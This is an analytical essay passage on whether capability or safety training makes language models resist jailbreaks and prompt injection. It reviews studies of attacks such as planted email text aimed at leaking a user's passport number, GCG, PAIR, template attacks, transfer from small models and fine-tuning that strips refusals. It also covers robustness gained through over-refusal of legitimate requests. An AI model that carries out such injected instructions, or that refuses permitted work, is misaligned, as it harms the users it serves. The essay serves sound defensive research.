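The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) found that models devoted a larger share of their reasoning to safety when they refused a harmful request than when a jailbreak worked. That share fell as the attacks became more complex. This is only a correlation, but it would explain why general reasoning ability doesn't reliably protect a model that hasn't learned to apply it to the attack.

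Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, report a more favorable result. They put nine frontier reasoning models under pressure over several turns, and most resisted significantly better than ordinary models trained to follow instructions. Misleading suggestions still worked on all nine. Comparisons between different models can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of training.

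Reasoning at run time does little to correct bad training. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a model trained on tampered data learned to insert advertisements, and it kept doing so about 80% of the time no matter how long it reasoned.

A written instruction can work well against attacks in ordinary text, even in a small model. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested warnings against prompt injection on five models in especially vulnerable situations. The warnings cut average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%, and a model with 4 billion parameters had the lowest remaining rate, 1.4%. The contrast with the untrained image model fits the rich-get-richer hypothesis, since any language model can read an injected sentence, while altered pixels can distort everything the model sees. However, the experiment did not vary the amount of reasoning.

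### Which depends on which

On images altered to fool Bard, reasoning added 6.5 points to the accuracy of the model without adversarial training and 11.0 points to that of the model with the most. Extensive adversarial training added 24.0 points when the models answered at once and 28.5 when they reasoned. Both comparisons give the same 4.5-point difference, which could mean that training makes reasoning more useful or that reasoning makes training more useful.

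Adversarial training helps more on its own than reasoning does, though. Extensive adversarial training without extra reasoning raised accuracy on those images from 38% to 62%, while reasoning without adversarial training added a few points at most, even in models with 72 and 90 billion parameters. For images, the evidence therefore favors the view that training lets a model use its capability over the view that capability multiplies the benefit of training. The text results are compatible with this, because o1 could resist unfamiliar attacks only if earlier training had taught it to read the input correctly and follow the rule it was given.

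To test whether greater capability raises the payoff from adversarial training, a study would have to give models of several sizes the same adversarial training and then vary how long each one reasons. McDonald and colleagues varied training and reasoning but did not adversarially train models of different sizes. Wu and colleagues varied reasoning, but their models differed in both size and training.

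## Capability and safety training in released models

A new model is usually more capable than the last one and has also had more safety training, so if it resists attacks better, either change could be the reason. Developers rarely disclose how much they spend on safety training, and they don't publish experiments on their released models that separate the two effects.

The regression that psychologists use for ability and training can be adapted to show the problem. With C for a model's capability, T for the amount of safety training it received, and L for the log-odds of a successful attack, it becomes:

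L = a − bC − dT − gCT

Here b is the protection from capability alone, d is the protection from training alone, and g is positive if capability raises the payoff from training on this scale. If a developer increases safety training in proportion to capability, so that T = kC, the equation becomes:

L = a − (b + dk)C − gkC²

A gap in robustness between two models could then come from b, d or g. Even if b and g are both zero, the more capable model will look more robust because its developer trained it harder. Comparing many models could show whether a plot of robustness against capability curves, as a positive g predicts. But the plot would also curve if spending on safety training grew faster than capability.

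### How Google trained Gemini against prompt injection

Google has published unusually detailed results from testing its Gemini models, which can read a user's email and calendar and call software functions to act on them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which a user asks Gemini to summarize an email or a meeting invitation that contains text planted by an attacker. The planted text is meant to make Gemini pass on private information from the conversation, such as the user's passport number.

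Three automated methods wrote the planted text. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) tries many wordings in ordinary language and drops the least promising. Actor-critic uses one model to propose wordings and another to suggest improvements. Beam search adds random tokens and keeps those that make success more likely. The attacker doesn't know the private information in advance, so a planted text has to work in many conversations. In every scenario, at least one method succeeded against Gemini 2.0 without defenses in over 70% of test conversations. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to create.

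While developing Gemini 2.5, Google generated thousands of successful prompt injections. It paired them with responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked, then trained the model on the pairs and added reinforcement learning. The training data included attacks on the email function but not on the calendar function.

| Function attacked | Attack | Success, Gemini 2.0 | Success, Gemini 2.5 |
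|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that the average attack success rate fell by about 47%, meaning percentage points, since it went from 89% to 42%. But an attacker can choose the best method, and on the calendar function that method still worked almost every time. Testing only with injections written for Gemini 2.0 would have missed this weakness. They succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and only 18% against Gemini 2.5, even though they used functions left out of the training.

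Shi and colleagues conclude that more capable models aren't necessarily more secure. An injection is an instruction, so a model that follows instructions better can be easier to attack. A weak model may also fail at the attacker's task without resisting the attack. They think Gemini 2.5's greater capability probably helps explain why attacks in ordinary language declined less than beam search did.

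If Gemini 2.5's greater capability made it more vulnerable, adversarial training achieved more than the table shows, because it also had to offset that extra vulnerability. But the table compares a less capable model without adversarial training to a more capable one with it. Without results for a version of Gemini 2.5 that had no adversarial training, nobody outside Google can tell how much of the change came from that training.

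Shi and colleagues also found that adversarial training need not noticeably harm a model's general ability. Their evidence includes Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1392 on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes between their answers. The score matched those of other top models at the time, which rules out a large loss, but it might have been higher without the training.

A warning reduced the success rate of TAP, the strongest attack on the calendar function, more than adversarial training did. When the researchers added an instruction after the retrieved text telling the model not to reveal private information, TAP's rate against Gemini 2.0 fell from 100% to 10.8%, even though the attack could adapt to the warning. With the same warning, the rate against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%. Adversarial training lowered the rate by about five percentage points with or without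 the warning, but the proportional reduction was much larger with it.

### Open models by size and training stage

Outside researchers can control more variables with open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Risk Under Pressure* tested Qwen2.5 chat models of three sizes on 200 harmful requests, allowing up to ten attempts per request. It measured how much computation an attacker used to succeed on half of the requests. The table compares GCG with a template attack, which inserts the request into one of eight prewritten prompts that disguise it.

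| Parameters | GCG, trillions of operations | Templates, trillions of operations | GCG success in ten attempts | Template success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 13.4 | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |

GCG needed 20 times as much computation against the largest model as against the smallest. But each GCG attempt runs the target model more than a hundred times, and the largest model is about 15 times bigger, so each attempt takes about 15 times as much computation. Only the remaining factor of about 1.3 reflects extra resistance. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence of resistance, because it doesn't depend on how much computation the model takes to run.

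Even that fall may overstate the benefit of size. The rates include requests that a model would have answered without any attack, and smaller models probably answer more such requests. Ten attempts is also a short GCG run, and Howe and colleagues found that longer runs could defeat models of every size.

Larger models were barely more resistant to template attacks, which still succeeded 94% of the time against the largest model. The cost of these attacks grew by a factor of 2.8, far less than model size did, so attackers apparently didn't need many more attempts.

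An attacker can also avoid most of the computation of searching on a large model by searching on a small one instead. Gibberish strings found on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters. Further searching on the small model didn't raise the rate much.

The paper's results for Tulu 3 show how much training can change a model's robustness while its size stays the same. The developers of this 8-billion-parameter model released a copy after each stage of training. The base model only predicts text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it from example conversations, preference training teaches it to favor better answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that a program can check. The table shows how often attacks succeed within ten attempts, including PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting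 the request.

| Tulu 3 after | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the model most of its resistance, but later training stages removed much of it. Template attacks succeeded 40 percentage points more often against the final model than against the model after supervised fine-tuning. Increasing Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters reduced the success rate of these attacks by only five points.

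*Risk Under Pressure* suggests that the preference data contained few attacks, and that rewarding a model only for correct answers can make it less likely to refuse when it should. Developers add these training stages to make a model more useful. If the stages work, a single model can become more capable and less robust during training.

Safety training can also have mixed effects. Qwen3-4B has a version with extra safety training through reinforcement learning, which allows a comparison of the model with and without that training.

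| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B with safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

The safety training helped against PAIR, hardly changed the final success rate of templates, and made GCG almost twice as successful. This is probably because the developers trained the model on attacks written in ordinary language, whereas GCG produces gibberish. The gains also varied by subject. For cybercrime and other illegal activities, attackers got more harmful answers per unit of computation from the safety-trained model than from the original.

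This experiment shows that the payoff from safety training depends on the attack, but it covers only one model size. The Qwen2.5 experiment covers three sizes but has no copies without safety training. Combining the two experiments can't fill in the missing values because their models and training differ.

### Comparing models from different companies

Comparisons across companies cover a much wider range of capability but hold fewer other factors constant. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 jailbreak methods against ten models.

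| Model | Parameters | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Not published | 16.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not published | 23.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Not published | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | Not published | 35.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 56.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not published | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 671 billion | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 61.8% |
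| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 61.9% |

The two largest models of known size were no more robust than Mistral-7B. The three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters differed by 20 points, so size is not the main influence here.

Xu and colleagues suggest that o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet do well because their developers taught them to reason about safety rules, had outsiders attack them before release, and combined several kinds of safety training. This is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis. They also had access to these models only through the companies' own services, so if a service filters requests or answers, the harmful ones it blocks count as the model's successes.

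The averages depend heavily on the choice of attacks. ReNeLLM, which disguises a harmful request as a harmless task, succeeded 79.5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never against Qwen2.5-Max. ActorBreaker, which works over several turns of conversation, succeeded 35.5% of the time against Claude and 73.0% against Qwen2.5-Max. A different mix of attacks could have reversed the ranking of these two models.

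Public competitions test models against people who can change tactics. In the contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. About 3.4% of the attacks succeeded, but every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behavior. On a subset of the tests, the success rate against most models came close to 100% within ten attempts.

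The most direct evidence on capability comes from a later contest, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), in which 464 people made 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and met a test of concealment. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and a model's family and training method mattered more than its capability.

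Attacks that had worked on the most robust models worked on others between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that had worked on vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones. This suggests that the ranking reflects real differences in resistance rather than just which models people attacked hardest. But models in a family share their data, design and safety methods, so a comparison of 13 models can't show which of these protects them.

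### What companies report about their own models

Anthropic publishes prompt-injection results in the system cards that accompany its model releases. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 99% of attacks would have succeeded within 100 attempts, so some scenarios seem much harder to attack than others.

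Anthropic has since replaced that test because its models had almost reached the best possible score. TechFeed reports that the new one has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and that Anthropic built it with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from the Opus 5 system card:

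| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

Robustness differs much more between companies than between models from the same company. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 describes the company's recent Opus and Mythos models as more capable than Sonnet 5, yet Sonnet 5 was almost as robust as Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was barely more robust than its predecessor. Opus 5 improved more, with an attack success rate almost two thirds lower than Opus 4.8's. Greater capability, better safety training or both could explain that drop, and the attack success rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

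Anthropic helped build this test, so it may resemble the attacks that Anthropic trains against, which would favor Claude. OpenAI, by contrast, reports in *GPT-Red* (2026), published in the same month as the Opus 5 results, that its latest models score near the maximum on the commonly used robustness tests. It has therefore trained a model to attack its other models so that it can fix the weaknesses this exposes. A model can evidently score almost perfectly on one test and still fail 20% of the time on another.

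A single attack success rate can't describe a model's robustness in general, because the rate depends on where the model is used. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The model's weights were the same throughout.

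Opus 5 has since done better in web browsers. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios are a random sample of what attackers might try, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Attackers won't choose at random, so their success rate could be higher.

Gray Swan also publishes its own results for many companies' models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which uses private test questions so that they stay out of training data. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injections succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie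 to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Models with open weights generally did worse. Their developers may spend less on safety training, but the closed models may also be more capable, so the gap shows how safety training and capability can change together. Gray Swan isn't entirely independent of the companies it ranks, since it helped build Anthropic's test and developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia ranked last, though, which suggests the partnership didn't get it a good score.

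In the tracker's jailbreak tests, requests for help with chemical weapons succeeded on a single attempt 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. iAfrica also reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so these rates understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

### Robustness bought with refusals

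Some of the improvement in released models may come from refusing more requests overall rather than better distinguishing malicious requests from legitimate ones. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

Xu and colleagues' table reports attack success for 13 attacks but doesn't show how often each model refuses harmless requests. o1-mini's lead in resisting attacks could therefore partly reflect a tendency to refuse more requests of all kinds.

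Defenses against prompt injection can also block legitimate requests. An agent that ignores every instruction in an email is hard to hijack, but it can't help a user who asks it to do what a colleague's email requests. Shi and colleagues raise a similar problem with the warning that protected Gemini so well. The warning prohibits sending private information, even when the user wants the agent to send it to someone they trust.

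Ignoring refusals of harmless requests could exaggerate a model's robustness and hide a benefit of capability. When researchers gave models with 7 and 32 billion parameters the same safety examples, the larger model's main advantage was that it refused fewer harmless requests, which a ranking by attack success would not have shown.

Developers could provide much better evidence without revealing what they spend on safety. Many already sell a small and a large model from the same generation. They could give both the same safety training and publish how often each model yields to attacks and refuses harmless requests, before and after the training. Those results would be enough to test whether the more capable model gained more.

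## Whether developers or attackers benefit more

Developers can spend more on safety training, but attackers can also spend more, so a model can get better training and still become easier to attack. Researchers who study conflict call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offense-defense balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* how this balance changes when both sides invest more.

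### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe define a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect from investing A against a defender who has invested D. To measure the balance, they choose a level of success, find the smallest A that achieves it, and calculate D ÷ A. A high ratio means a small investment in attack can overcome a large investment in defense. If the ratio rises as D grows, greater investment on both sides favors the attacker.

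Their model of hacking shows how the advantage can shift between attacker and defender. A program has N unknown flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't already found and fixed it. If the attacker spends A units of effort and the defender spends D, each no more than N, the attacker can expect A × (N − D) ÷ N usable flaws. The table shows what happens in a program with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

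| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Of those, flaws the defender missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

At low effort, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more effort gives the attacker more to exploit. Beyond five units of effort, the defender has already fixed most of the additional flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, in which a border has weak points until the defender has enough troops to cover all of it.

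Defenders eventually gain the advantage only if flaws are few enough to find and defenders find them faster than new ones appear. Language models may not meet these conditions. They accept far more possible inputs than anyone could test, and each new model may bring new weaknesses. Training on one attack does protect against similar ones, so developers don't need to find every dangerous input, but this protection is limited. For example, gibberish at the start of a text fooled models that had learned to resist it at the end. If developers have found only a small share of the weaknesses in their models, more spending on both sides would favor attackers.

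### How fast the attacker's cost rises

Howe and colleagues measured a version of this balance. For models with different amounts of adversarial training, they estimated how much computation GCG, their main attack, needed to succeed 2% of the time. They then plotted attack compute against training compute, with both axes on logarithmic scales. If A is the attack compute and D the training compute, a straight line on that plot means

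A = kD^s

where s is the slope and k is a constant. With a slope of 1, doubling the training doubles the attacker's cost, so attack success stays at 2% when both sides double their compute. The slopes were below 1 at every model size that Howe and colleagues studied. Attackers therefore gain when both sides double, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio D ÷ A keeps rising as training grows.

Suppose the slope is 0.5. Doubling the training then multiplies the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate by 2^0.5, or 1.41. An attacker who also doubles their compute has 1.41 times what they need, so their success rate rises above 2%. To keep it at 2%, something else must raise the compute needed by another factor of 1.41.

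| Slope | Attacker's cost when training doubles | Further increase needed for the defense to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19 times | 1.68 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 1.19 times |
| 1 | 2 times | None |

Larger models could provide the further increase. As models grew, attackers needed more compute to overcome the same amount of training compute. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

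Part of this shift is automatic, because each step of training and each step of an attack takes more compute on a larger model. If a developer doubles a model's size and trains it for the same number of rounds, and GCG needs as many steps to fool it as before, both the developer's compute and the attacker's double. The defense has then kept pace without the model becoming harder to fool. With a slope of 0.5, doubling the model's size supplies the missing factor of 1.41 in this way.

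A better test is to express both sides' compute as a share of pretraining compute, which for Pythia cancels the increase that comes automatically with model size. Howe and colleagues found that, by this measure, larger models were still harder to attack after adversarial training worth 0.001% of pretraining compute. Before adversarial training, GCG needed more steps against larger Pythia models but about the same number against Qwen2.5 models of every size, so the extra compute needed to attack a larger Qwen2.5 model went mostly to running the model.

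The forecast that defenders will win in the long run extends these trends far beyond the data. The largest adversarially trained model had 11.6 billion parameters, and most of the evidence comes from tasks with two possible answers. The slopes were even less favorable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. If the number of training examples needed eventually stops falling as models grow, as Canale's cost exponents suggest it might, part of the defender's gain from size would stop growing too.

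### A one-off cost against a cost per attack

In the plot, training compute covers the whole training run, which helps defend the model against every later attack. But attack compute covers only a single input, because Howe and colleagues divided the compute used to attack a set of examples by the number of examples. An attack can therefore use much less compute than the training even if the training was worthwhile.

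For example, suppose that training takes a million units of compute and that an email written with one unit fools the model 2% of the time. An attacker then needs about 50 emails for one success, which takes 50 units, or one 20,000th of what the developer used. But the comparison becomes more favorable to the developer as attackers seek more successes, and to get 20,000 they must together use as much compute as the developer did.

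Reusable attacks would take less computation per success. Howe and colleagues searched for a separate string of gibberish for each text. An attacker who found wording that worked on many requests would have to search only once and could share the wording with others.

The amount of computation an attack needs at the start matters as much as how fast that amount rises. In *Risk Under Pressure*, attacking 200 requests with GCG took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request. Attacks using prewritten templates took 9 to 18 seconds per request. If training made a three-minute attack 100 times longer, it would take five hours on the same processor, which a determined attacker could easily manage. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so attacks on the largest current models would take more computation, but the starting amount is still very low.

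*Risk Under Pressure* argues that a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, without expecting to stop them all. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. It says that a defense that can be broken with a day's work on ordinary hardware isn't computationally secure in the cryptographic sense. The appropriate standard depends on the harm. Spammers will stop when a successful email costs more than it earns, so raising their cost is enough. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon needs to succeed only once and may be willing to pay much more.

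### What the slopes leave out

In Howe and colleagues' comparison, attackers can use more compute, but they keep the same method and always search for attacks on the model they want to fool. Real attackers might also improve their chances by changing methods or searching on a different model.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models try to jailbreak each other in more than 600 pairings, using four methods that imitate human attackers. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target's score passed the attacker's. Their median curve is ln(odds of success) = 1.73g − 0.79, where g is the attacker's score minus the target's, with both scores in log-odds. When the scores are equal, attacks succeed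 about 31% of the time within 25 attempts, and if both sides then improve equally, the rate stays the same. A deployed model doesn't improve, however, so each stronger attacker increases the risk to it. The curve also implies that human attackers would succeed less often as models overtake them. Four early Llama models resisted much better than their scores predicted, probably because of unusually heavy safety training, so the curve describes typical models rather than the most that training can achieve.

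Attackers can also design an attack around a particular defense, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Two of the defenses change the prompt, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Prewritten attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Three of the 12 defenses trained models on attacks, including Meta-SecAlign, which Chen and colleagues also found weak against adaptive attackers.

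Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computation to find out whether each defense could fail at all, so their results don't provide a slope. Howe and colleagues did measure the compute an attack needs. They ran GCG afresh on each trained model but didn't redesign it to exploit how the model had been trained. A better attack would probably need less compute at every level of training, but neither paper shows whether the reduction would be greater for small or large models.

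Part of a larger model's advantage is automatic, because each step of an attacker's search takes more compute, but the attacker can avoid this by searching on a smaller model. When *Risk Under Pressure* tested this, each search step on the small model took roughly a sixteenth of the compute it would have taken on the large one. The resulting attacks worked on only a minority of requests, but the larger model's developer would see nothing suspicious until the attacker sent the finished attack.

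Attackers have the most freedom when a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone can then train the model to give harmful answers. Panfilov and colleagues used brief further training to remove the refusals from 22 open models so that the models would agree to act as attackers. Safety training offers little protection against someone who can undo it, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. In prompt injection, the victim or a company the victim uses runs the model, so the attacker can't alter that copy. But the attacker can still practice on an identical copy as often as they like without anyone noticing.

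Greater capability also makes a model a more attractive target, as Howe and colleagues point out. Suppose, for example, that an attack on a small model costs $10 and earns $5, so nobody bothers. A larger model costs four times as much to attack, but it can make payments for its user, and a successful attack earns $500. Attackers will target the larger model more often, even though it is more robust.

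Attackers can choose both the most valuable model and its weakest point. *Risk Under Pressure* measured the compute that template attacks needed to get harmful answers to half of the requests on a subject. For a Qwen3 model with extra safety training, that compute varied about fivefold between subjects, with cybercrime at the low end and harassment at the high end. A model that resists attacks well on average can therefore still be weak on the subject an attacker cares about most. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of a thinly held border illustrates the same problem.

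### What developers have on their side

The slopes also leave out several advantages that developers have over attackers. A company that runs its own model can fix a weakness once for all its users, whereas an employer has to train every member of staff. Attackers can share their discoveries, but the developer is more likely to learn of an attack that is widely shared. However, fixing a language model helps less than fixing ordinary software, because training against an attack usually makes it less likely to succeed without ruling it out.

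Developers can also keep a model's internals secret. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the weights, those who see the probabilities of possible next words, and those who see only the final text. A company that sells access can show customers only the text, which prevents them from running GCG on the model directly. This may help less than it seems, because Nasr and colleagues consider attacks that use a model's internal calculations unreliable on language models and generally recommend methods that work on the text itself. In their online contest, which had more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, including those where prewritten attacks had always failed.

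Monitoring and access limits work best against attackers who need many attempts. According to Nasr and colleagues, a standard GCG search queries its target 256,000 times to find one short string, and a company would easily notice that many related requests from one customer. Limits could also help against attackers who need far fewer attempts. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 rarely succeeded on the first attempt but usually did within 100, so suspending accounts after a few suspicious requests would remove much of the risk from each attacker.

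These limits can block honest customers, such as security researchers who test models for a living. An attacker can also evade them by opening many accounts or doing most of the searching on another model. Prompt injections are especially hard to limit, because an attacker who plants text on a popular web page gets one attempt on each visitor's agent, and no single account looks suspicious.

Developers can combine several defenses. Howe and colleagues note that companies probably use separate safeguard models to check the main model's inputs and outputs, and the slopes in their paper don't count the extra work these safeguards create for attackers. If three safeguards each stopped 70% of attacks independently, only 2.7% would get through. In practice the same attack might get past all three, especially if they are similar models. Nasr and colleagues tested each defense alone, so their results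 don't show how well a combination would work.

Automated attack-finding may be the developers' advantage most closely tied to capability. A developer can have one model attack another and train on the attacks that succeed, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. Before a release, the developer can also use the new model as the attacker, while outsiders have only older or weaker models. Once the model goes on sale, outsiders can use it too, although the developer can still restrict what customers do with it.

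Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automation could also help defenders because automated tools may find the same flaws as one another more often than people do. If the attacker and defender each find five of the ten flaws in the earlier example, the attacker has 2.5 usable flaws on average when the searches are unrelated and none when both find the same five. Developers would benefit in the same way if attackers used tools like theirs, but they would benefit less against people, whom Nasr and colleagues describe as still better than automated methods at finding attacks on the strongest models and defenses.

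Training methods that use less compute could also improve the slopes. GCG uses a lot of compute because it has to search for words that fool the model. Howe and colleagues think that methods that disturb the model's internal state directly instead might change the slopes in the defender's favor. But attackers may also find methods that use less compute.

### Research on attack and defense

Published research focuses more on attack than defense. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers among those cited by 16 major reviews of AI security and privacy, a ratio of 1.24. The average ratio in 15 other surveys was 2.15, though a few lopsided surveys raise that average. The averages Zhang gives for the full set of 21 surveys imply a ratio of about 1.6.

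The balance between attack and defense papers varies by venue. Security conferences and journals had 2.1 attack papers for each defense paper, while AI venues had 1.12. NeurIPS and ICML, two leading AI conferences, published more papers on defense than on attack. A different selection of reviews could also have changed the overall ratio considerably, because the most attack-heavy reviews each covered a particular type of attack and those that leaned toward defense covered a defensive method.

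Zhang thinks the incentives favor attack because an attack paper needs only one convincing failure, while a defense paper must show that its method works against many attacks without making the model less useful. Academics can also demonstrate an attack in a laboratory, but may need a company's help to protect its product. This is a reasonable explanation for an imbalance, though the counts don't test it.

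The counts are weak evidence of which side benefits more. Zhang notes that companies often don't publish their defenses, so the literature probably understates defensive work. Published attacks can also help developers, who can train on them. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defenses, and their team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who presumably told their coworkers what they had learned. Published attacks are more dangerous for developers who lack the staff to follow the literature and for people who use models that nobody updates.

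### Fraudsters adapt too

In most trials of fraud and phishing training, the researchers or employers write the test messages in advance, so the attacks don't adapt to the training. A real fraudster whose email stops working can write another. In the trial at UC San Diego Health, the choice of email mattered far more than the training, so a fraudster who kept only the best-performing emails could easily cancel out the training's benefit.

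Fraudsters also choose their victims. An email costs almost nothing to send, so they can write to thousands of people and concentrate on those who reply. If one company trains its staff well, they may move on to another, and a trial inside the first company would show fewer losses even if total losses stayed the same. The investment-fraud trial suggests that able people may gain more from training, but fraudsters have a reason to try harder with those who are also wealthy.

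People have an equivalent of the developer's shared fix. If one employee reports a phishing email, the company can delete it from every inbox, including those of colleagues who would have clicked. Training a few alert employees to report suspicious messages could therefore protect many others whose behavior training would not have changed.
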